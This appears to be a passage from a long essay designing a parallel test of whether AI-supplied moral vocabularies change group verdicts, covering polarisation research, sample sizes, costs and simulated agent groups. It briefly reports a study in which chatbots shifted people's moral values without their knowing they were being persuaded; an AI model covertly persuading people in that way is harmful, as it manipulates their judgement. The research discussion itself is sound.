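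Agreement in principle is the easiest kind to repeat across groups. *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research* reports that two Australian juries of 20 people each, held in 2023, both supported sharing general practice data for research in principle. The Sydney jury then attached 24 recommendations to its support, and the Melbourne jury attached 19.

### Why similar groups can end up apart

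Discussion can widen an existing difference between groups. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. In a working paper with the same title, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that members of each group grew more alike in their views while the two cities moved further apart.

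The groups in a parallel test wouldn't be sorted by city, but small groups can still be lopsided by chance. If half the participants favour V at the start, 29 per cent of groups of eight will begin with at least six members on the same side. If discussion then strengthens whichever side is ahead, two groups in the same arm could reach opposite verdicts.

There is good evidence that this doesn't happen routinely. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 Deliberative Polls, which are events designed to make people weigh arguments from all sides. They placed each group's average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured polarisation as:

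P = (average after − average before) × S

Here S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they found no strong or regular polarisation, and if anything a faint drift towards the middle. The groups in a parallel test would be mixed and would hear several sides, so these polls are probably a better guide than Colorado. The average can show that groups have no general tendency to polarise, but it would also be near zero if half the groups became more extreme and half became more moderate, so the organisers also need to know how much results vary among similar groups.

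Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, show how widely results can vary between parallel groups. They randomly assigned American Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" and asked whether they agreed with statements on 20 unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers. In eight worlds, people could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while in the other two they could not.

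The parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the two worlds without this information. With it, the average gap between them more than doubled. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more inclined to agree than Republicans in at least one world and less inclined in at least one other. The party gap among the first ten people to answer in each world had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later, compared with only 0.18 for the gap in the worlds without the information. Squaring these correlations shows that the early answers account for 45 per cent of the variation in the later gap, and the answers given without the information account for 3 per cent.

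Someone who saw only one of these worlds would probably have looked for a deep reason why Democrats held the views they did. An experiment with one group per arm would invite the same mistake. If the only group with the care vocabulary reaches V, the cause may be the first person who spoke rather than the vocabulary. Larger groups wouldn't remove this problem, since each world in the main experiment already had about 230 people.

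The experiment did use issues on which few people had firm opinions, and participants didn't discuss them. Social influence often fails to keep a less appealing answer in the lead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tried to explain when it succeeds. In their model, people choose between two options one after another, knowing what earlier people chose. They compare d, the gap between the options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, with M, the jump in an option's chances when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If M is larger than d, the less appealing option can stay ahead indefinitely.

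Suppose that when a room is evenly split, the next person has a 45 per cent chance of backing V and a 55 per cent chance of backing the opposite verdict, so d is 0.10. If M is 0.20, the chance of backing V is 35 per cent when V is just behind and 55 per cent when it is just ahead. A small lead for V can then last, because more than half the newcomers back V. If M is only 0.06, the chance is 48 per cent when V is just ahead, so a small lead tends to shrink. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with parallel worlds, on politics, facts and taste, and found that less appealing options stayed ahead when M was larger than d and rarely did otherwise.

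The organisers want a question on which people are divided, since otherwise every arm would give the same answer. But such a question is likely to have a small d, and a group's verdict depends most on luck when d is small. Collecting private answers before the discussion helps, because each member then forms her own position before hearing anyone else's. Choosing the first speaker at random would also help.

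### How many groups each arm needs

The two pairs of English juries allow a rough estimate. Their changes differed by about 16 points on average. If juries' changes follow a normal distribution, the average gap between two of them is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is about 14 points. For two arms with k groups each, the 90 per cent interval around the gap is then:

observed gap ± 1.645 × 14 × √(2/k)

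In the earlier example, the parties and continuity arms differed by 4 points and the margin for agreement was 10. With one group per arm, the interval would extend 33 points either way, so the result would mean almost nothing. With four groups per arm, it would still run from about −12 to 20. The organisers would need a little over 40 groups per arm to narrow the interval to between −1 and 9 and conclude that the arms agree.

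These figures come from only four juries, which voted yes or no about health data. Average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 might vary less, while groups of eight would probably vary more than juries of 17 or 18. But one or two groups per arm would be enough only if the estimate were far too high.

### Whether any group is still free of AI's influence

Organisers can keep AI out of the room, for example by collecting phones when groups meet in person, but they can't remove what people have already learned from AI systems. Even someone who has never used a chatbot may have picked up ideas from one through a colleague or an article written with its help.

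Random assignment should spread this kind of influence evenly across the arms, so the organisers could still measure what a glossary adds to it. But they could no longer show that V doesn't depend on AI, because a no-AI arm that already shares the AI systems' leanings will tend to agree with the AI arms.

Spiro, whose measurements of AI forecasting errors came up earlier, also tested whether AI bias had reached human forecasters. He used 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd did tend to move towards what AI models would have said. But the models were often right, and the crowd may simply have been learning about the world. Spiro separated the two with this equation:

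change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (AI forecast − old forecast)

The pull towards the truth, β₁, was 0.061. The additional pull towards the AI forecast, β₂, was 0.023 and not significantly different from zero. If the AI forecast was 20 points above the crowd's, that estimate implies that it raised the crowd's forecast by about half a point.

This is weak reassurance. The 95 per cent interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the pull toward the AI models' forecasts could have been as strong as the pull toward the truth. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are experienced and were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The second forecast was made only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the AI forecasts came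 from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence about people who have now had years to get used to AI advice.

Another of Spiro's findings raises a different problem for the no-AI arm. He compared how far people and models overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, and both people and models overestimated events in technology by about 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, and part of the early match may arise because he scored both sides against the same outcomes. But Spiro's explanation that the models learned their biases from people is plausible. If so, the no-AI arm and the AI arms could share a leaning towards V even if AI had never influenced anyone in the no-AI arm. Their agreement would show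 that people can arrive at V without AI, but not whether there is any other reason to accept V.

There are some partial remedies. The organisers can ask participants how often they use AI and compare heavy users with people who rarely use it, though these people will differ in other ways. They can also search the no-AI groups' transcripts for phrases from the AI glossaries. If people who have never seen a glossary talk about "absent parties", the phrase has reached them some other way.

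Older juries may be the closest we have to a clean no-AI arm. The juries of 2016 and 2021 all reached their conclusions before ChatGPT existed, and the organisers published detailed records of the design. Researchers could put the 2016 questions to new juries, some with AI vocabularies and some without. If the new no-AI juries voted much as the old ones did, we would have less reason to think that AI had already changed people's answers. A different vote would be harder to interpret, because people have lived through a pandemic since 2016. With so few old juries to compare, researchers could detect only a large change.

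### When a group lacks the concept

Suppose someone had run a parallel test in 1974 on whether Carmita Wood had a good reason to leave her job, and had given only some groups the phrase "sexual harassment". The groups without it might well have called her reasons personal, as the New York Department of Labor did. Treating their verdict as evidence against the phrase would have been a mistake, since they may have disagreed because they lacked it.

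The earlier calculation can show how much this matters. With a complete shared pull, all three AI arms reach V with a probability of 0.512 if it reflects growth and 0.5 if it does not, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. Now add a no-AI arm that the pull doesn't affect. If people can see the merits of V without any new concept, this arm reaches V with a probability of 0.8 if V reflects growth and 0.5 if it does not. When all four arms agree, the ratio is:

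(0.512 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.41 / 0.25 ≈ 1.64

Someone who began at 50 per cent should now be 62 per cent confident that V reflects growth, instead of 51 per cent. Adding one group without AI therefore raises that confidence more than adding the second and third AI suppliers did together.

But suppose people can see the merits of V only with the new concept. The no-AI arm then has to guess, and reaches V with probability 0.5 whether or not V reflects growth. The ratio is (0.512 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5), which is 1.02 again.

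| Can people see the merits of V without the new concept? | No-AI arm reaches V | No-AI arm rejects V |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | ratio 1.64, confidence 62% | ratio 0.41, confidence 29% |
| No | ratio 1.02, confidence 51% | ratio 1.02, confidence 51% |

The organisers won't know which row applies. If they think each is equally likely, the no-AI arm reaches V with a probability of 0.65 when V reflects growth, and its agreement gives a ratio of 1.33. Supporters of a new concept may be tempted to claim the first row when the no-AI arm agrees with them and the second when it doesn't. The organisers should therefore ask them before the test whether a thoughtful group could reach V without the concept.

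Influence from outside the test lowers the figures further. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the AI systems' pull has already reached the no-AI arm and moves it to the same conclusion as the AI arms. Without growth, the no-AI arm then joins the AI arms at V with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the ratio falls from 1.64 to 1.37. If the chance is one in two, the ratio falls to 1.09.

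The no-AI arm is also useful to people who judge growth by how someone changed. Comparing groups with different vocabularies can't reveal a consideration that all the vocabularies steer people away from. A group without any vocabulary has nothing to direct its attention, so it may be the one that mentions the nurse, who would have to refuse a woman begging for help. None of the three AI vocabularies has a word for the nurse. If several no-AI groups discuss the nurse and none of the others do, the organisers have found something that the glossaries led the other groups to overlook.

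### What the other arms can repair

The human-vocabulary arm deals with part of the problem, because its groups have new concepts that did not come from an AI system. Suppose V is visible only with a new concept, and the human-written set contains a suitable one. This arm then reaches V with probability 0.8 if V reflects growth and 0.5 if it does not. If it reaches V, the ratio returns to 1.64, whether or not the no-AI arm also reaches V.

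If the human set lacks the right concept, groups without AI are guessing too, and their agreement adds nothing. If the set contains it, the AI system may have learned the concept from the same philosophers, and the ratio should then be lower. These groups are most informative when the people who write their entries reach a similar idea by another route. For example, a hospice nurse who had read no philosophy might write an entry about "the one who has to live it". If groups with her entry reached V, it would be harder to attribute their conclusion to either the AI system or the literature it learned from.

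In the swap phase, no-AI groups receive an AI vocabulary after they have given their first verdict. Comparing each group's verdicts before and after removes the differences that come from who is in it. Some groups get a second discussion with no new vocabulary, which shows how much would have changed anyway. A group that has learned to see Ruth as a signer and a successor can't unlearn the idea, so the organisers have to collect the verdicts without AI first.

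If the no-AI groups move to V once they have the glossary, the organisers can try to find out whether they moved because of an insight or because of the pull of the words. To do this, they would add a step for half of the groups. Before handing over the parties vocabulary, they would state its main consideration in ordinary words, which is that the woman who will have pneumonia can't take part in the decision Ruth is making now. If that sentence moves as many groups as the glossary does, the consideration itself is probably what moves them, and the groups can discuss whether it is a good one. If the sentence moves hardly anyone and the glossary moves nearly everyone, the sentence may have lost part of the idea, as translations of "absent party" tend to, or the words themselves may be persuading people. Participants who have seen both versions are well placed to say what the sentence left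 out. The organisers can then add it and try the plain version on groups that have seen neither.

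## What a test would cost and when it would be worth running

Nearly every safeguard described so far requires more groups, and groups are the main expense. The number needed depends mostly on how small a difference between arms the organisers want to rule out and how much group members influence one another.

### Working out the number of people

Lakens gives a formula for the number of people each arm needs in an equivalence test, if everyone answers independently:

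n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin, in standard deviations of people's answers. If the organisers accept a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring agreement, z₁ is 1.645. If they want an 80 per cent chance of finding agreement when two arms are really identical, z₂ is 1.28. With a margin of 0.4, n is about 107. A margin of 0.4 equals the 10-point margin used earlier if answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points.

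People in the same group don't answer independently, because they hear the same arguments. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) describes ignoring this dependence as a particularly common error. The correction multiplies the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of people in a group and c is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With groups of 12 and c = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1. Each arm then needs about 225 people, or 19 groups, and five arms need 95 groups and 1,140 people.

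The value of c is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but those values come from other kinds of studies. The table shows the total number of people in five arms, with 12 people in each group.

| Margin | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 540 | 840 | 1,140 | 1,740 |
| 0.3 | 960 | 1,500 | 2,040 | 3,060 |
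| 0.2 | 2,160 | 3,360 | 4,500 | 6,900 |

Results from the English juries suggest that c = 0.1 may be too low. The juries' changes had a standard deviation of about 14 points, which corresponds to c = 0.25 if individual answers vary by 25 points. Each arm would then need 34 groups. The earlier figure of just over 40 was higher because it allowed for a 4-point gap between the arms.

Smaller groups would require fewer people but more facilitators. With c = 0.1, reducing the group size from 12 to 6 lowers the total from 1,140 people to 810 but raises the number of groups from 95 to 135.

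Even 1,140 people may be too few. If all five arms were identical, each pair would have an 80 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that all ten pairs passed would be only about 30 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 32 groups per arm, or 1,920 people. The organisers could partly avoid this problem by declaring in advance that only the three AI arms have to agree. With 19 groups per arm, the chance of that would be about 59 per cent.

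The calculation also assumes that the real difference is zero. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the largest gap between two AI models' effects was about 0.14 standard deviations. A real difference of that size between two arms would be well inside the margin, but it would reduce the chance of showing agreement from 80 per cent to about 60 per cent.

### What the groups would cost

Each member of the January 2016 juries in Greater Manchester received £400 for three days, according to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries. Paying 1,140 people at that rate would cost £456,000. To recruit jurors, the organisers approached a community choir and a retirement community, and advertised on websites for jobs and research volunteers.

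Payments are only part of the cost. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the cost of a British assembly of 50 to 250 people at £150,000 to £750,000, depending on its size, its length and how much of it is online. Two Irish assemblies cost more. The assembly on drug use met six times and cost €1.6 million, as Mc Donagh reports in *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. An earlier assembly, on gender equality, had 99 members and cost over €1.5 million. Its accounts, in the Citizens' Assembly's *Procurement and Costs*, list €229,000 for recruitment, facilitation and note-taking, €93,000 for travel and members' expenses, and €87,000 for venues, catering and accommodation. These items make up just over a quarter of the total, and the accounts leave out staff salaries.

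Budgets can also understate the resources an assembly uses. Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for one, but New America's *Dollars for Democracy* puts its value at closer to half a million dollars, including private support and volunteered staff time.

The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* gives averages from an international database, though not every organiser reported costs. The average citizens' jury had 46 members, met for five days and cost £83,932, or about £365 per person per day. The average citizens' assembly had 85 members, met for nine days and cost £758,094, or about £991 per person per day. The table applies these rates to 1,140 people for three days.

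| What the estimate includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Payments of £400 each and nothing else | £456,000 |
| Full costs at the average rate for citizens' juries | £1.25 million |
| Full costs at the average rate for citizens' assemblies | £3.4 million |

The lower of the two full estimates is probably closer to the actual cost, since 95 groups can share one factsheet, one set of glossaries and one design. Groups that meet at the same time would still need separate facilitators.

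Experiments on individuals are far cheaper than juries. The 200 people in Rahman and colleagues' study took a median of 28.8 minutes and earned $11.96 an hour, or about $1,150 in all. They came from the recruitment platform Prolific, which adds a third for academic customers (Prolific, *What is your pricing?*). That brings the total to about $1,500, less than the cost of putting two people through a three-day jury.

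A middle option is for each of the 1,140 people to join one three-hour video discussion. At Prolific's recommended minimum of £9 an hour, recruiting and paying them would cost about £41,000, plus the facilitators' fees. This would save the organisers over a million pounds, but participants would have an afternoon to think instead of three days. People who judge growth by how a group changed are the most likely to object to the shorter time, because they most want to see slow changes.

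### Costs that are not money

DemocracyNext's *before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, allows at least two months to secure a commitment from the authorities and design an assembly, and up to two more to choose members by lottery. It also recommends at least four full days of deliberation, often spread over months. With ten teams of facilitators each running one group a week, 95 groups would take about ten weeks, and the later measurement several more. A decision that waits for the test could easily be delayed by nine months. Meanwhile, doctors would go on treating or not treating patients like Ruth under the existing rules.

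The participants would give up 3,420 days between them, roughly what one person works in 15 years. Some people enjoy taking part, and one of the 2016 jurors felt "empowered to make a good decision". But people who can't leave a job or a sick relative for three days won't come, however well the organisers pay, and in a test about dementia those people include many who know the most about the disease.

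The ethical downside is hardest to estimate. In a drug trial, doctors may assign treatments at random if they don't know which is better. The organisers can justify assigning the three AI vocabularies at random in the same way, since they don't know which is best. This doesn't justify using the deliberately one-sided vocabularies in the pilot or the absurd definitions in the test of deference, because both are meant to show how far a poor set of concepts moves people.

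A debriefing may not undo the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports shifts of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations on the day and 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later, among people who did not know the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Their views on how severely the acts should be punished did not shift, so the influence may have been narrower than those figures suggest. Even so, someone who learned a slanted definition of "carry-over" in March might use it in May when a hospital asks her whether to treat her father.

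The organisers can reduce this risk by leaving out anyone who is making such a decision for a relative, giving everyone in the pilot the opposing vocabulary before they go home, and repeating the explanation at the follow-up. They should also use the one-sided vocabularies on as few people as possible. If the vocabularies moved the groups as far apart as the two versions of GPT-4o did in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, about 20 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference.

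### Could AI agents replace the groups?

Simulated groups would remove almost all of these costs. The organisers could give each AI agent the background and opinions of a real person, let the agents talk, and run 95 groups in a morning. Several studies from 2026 compare such groups with real ones.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 groups of people discussing a logic puzzle in which they had to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started with that person's answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The matching groups of agents reached full agreement 85 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent when the model reasoned at length before answering.

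Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 99 per cent of groups, but in 74 per cent of groups they agreed on a wrong answer. About a fifth of human participants never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did.

Simulated groups may not always agree too much, which would make their error harder to correct. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and there the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. With only five groups and 20 students, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers can't take a correction from a logic puzzle and apply it to a question like Ruth's.

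*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,320 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. In another 660 runs, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion. Before discussion, the agents' survey answers were about a third as far apart as people's (the average distance between two members was about 6.5 for agents and 18.8 for people). After discussion, people's answers were closer together and the agents' were slightly further apart.

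Part of this gap comes from the design. The agents in most groups were copies of one model with identical instructions, and Flechtner had set the models to always give their most probable answer. Groups that mixed models from different companies had a starting diversity of about 9.5, still only half the human figure. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave agents personas based on real participants' answers. This raised diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the agents' scores on the Deliberative Reason Index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about what to do. People had come to agree more about both, and the increase was larger for what to do.

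A real poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans deliberated about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, allows a more direct comparison. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from the records of real respondents and ran them through a shorter version of the process with six different models. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57 to 59 per cent. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, but with every model a majority opposed finishing the reactors by the end. The results were much the same when the agents couldn't see one another's messages, so discussion explained little of the change.

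The proposed test has a further difficulty, because a simulated no-AI arm would consist entirely of AI systems. If the agents lean toward the same conclusions as the suppliers, all five arms will agree for that reason.

Agents can still help with the preparations. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to bring out arguments, which the organisers could compare with the factsheet to see what it omits. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using simulated participants to check whether different kinds of people would understand a question the same way. If agents read a glossary entry in two ways, it probably needs rewriting before the organisers pay 228 people to use it.

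### When the result could change a decision

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would lead someone to act differently. Suppose a health minister will change the law in line with V only if she is at least 75 per cent confident that V reflects value growth, and she is now at 50 per cent. On the earlier figures, agreement among three independent AI arms would raise her confidence to 80 per cent, and she would change the law. If the arms moved together with a probability of 0.39, agreement would raise it only to 65 per cent. She would leave the law alone whatever the three arms concluded, so the test would be a waste of money for her. Before recruiting anyone, the organisers can do this calculation with the people who will use the result.

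The stakes also have to be high. If a test costs £1.25 million and has a 5 per cent chance of correcting a mistaken decision, it pays for itself only if the correction is worth at least £25 million. Correcting a national rule on treating people with dementia might be worth that much, but correcting one hospital's policy almost certainly wouldn't be.

Irreversible decisions are the best candidates for a test. If a government can adopt a policy, see how it works and repeal it, experience may teach it more than any test. In Ruth's case, if doctors treat her pneumonia and later decide that her instructions should have bound them, they can follow the instructions at her next infection. If they let her die, they can't correct a mistake. So there is more reason to test before starting to enforce such instructions than before letting patients override them. The same reasoning applies to any plan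 to lock in a society's values, or an AI system's, in a way that later generations could not undo.

The test is not worth running if people already agree on the verdict, if better facts would settle the matter, or if the decision can't wait.

### A cheaper version in stages

The organisers could spend the money in stages, because disagreement is often easier to find than agreement. They could begin by testing individuals online, with 100 people in each of seven conditions (the five arms and two one-sided vocabularies). At half an hour per person and £9 an hour, this would cost about £4,200, including Prolific's fee.

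This stage can end the test in two ways. If even the one-sided vocabularies don't make people's answers differ, the question is too insensitive, and the organisers should choose another. If answers in two AI arms differ so much that the whole 95 per cent interval for the gap lies outside the margin, the verdict clearly depends on who supplied the concepts, at least for people thinking alone. With 100 people per arm, this second result requires an observed gap of about 0.68 standard deviations. A real gap of 0.9, like the one between the duty scores of people who used the two versions of GPT-4o, would produce it 94 per cent of the time, but a real gap of 0.6 would do so less than a third of the time, so this stage can reliably detect only large differences.

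If neither happens, the organisers run the first eight groups in each AI arm for the full three days, which costs about £315,000. This also gives them their first real estimates of c and of how many people drop out. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilot work to make such estimates, not to predict the size of an effect. If two arms now clearly disagree, the organisers stop the test. Otherwise they run the remaining 71 groups, including all those in the human-vocabulary and no-AI arms. The early look can't make a false finding of agreement more likely, provided the organisers use it only to stop for disagreement.

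Suppose the test has a 40 per cent chance of stopping after the first stage and, if it continues, a 25 per cent chance of stopping after the second. With these invented probabilities, the expected cost is about £610,000, half the cost of running every stage.

Staging has drawbacks. An organiser who stops after the online stage won't learn whether discussion would have brought the arms back into agreement. The no-AI groups also meet later than many of the AI groups, so a widely reported court case about dementia could influence one arm more than another. Those who judge growth by how people changed have less reason to stop when the arms disagree, since groups that disagree raise the best objections to each other's views. They might spend the money saved on having the first 24 groups answer each other's arguments.

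### Weeks of deliberation and years of it

Even the full test lasts only a few weeks, and some of the changes that matter most take much longer. Rahman and colleagues note that the order in which a person ranks values usually changes gradually, over years. Callard's student may need that long to love music. Groups that agree after three days may simply not have had time to diverge, and groups that disagree might have come to agree with more time. On this objection, the test measures people's first reactions to new words and gives very little evidence of what they would conclude on reflection.

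The objection is right about the distant future, since agreement after a few weeks is weak evidence of agreement after 20 years. A longer test would have its own problems, because people would meet the other groups' ideas in ordinary life, many would drop out, and the AI systems that wrote the vocabularies would be long obsolete by the end.

Most decisions are made without 20 years of reflection, which is the best reply to the objection that differences between the groups might disappear in time. A family at a hospital bedside has hours, and a parliamentary committee may have a few weeks. If they consult an AI system, they will decide while its concepts are still new to them, as the groups in the test do. They need to know whether the choice of AI supplier changes the verdict under these conditions.

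The organisers could also study longer-term effects cheaply. Asking all 1,140 people to answer new cases for an hour each year would cost about £14,000 a year at Prolific's rates. They would have to set aside enough groups at the start that never swap vocabularies. If the arms' answers diverged over five years, an agreement reached after three days would no longer be a good reason to make V permanent.
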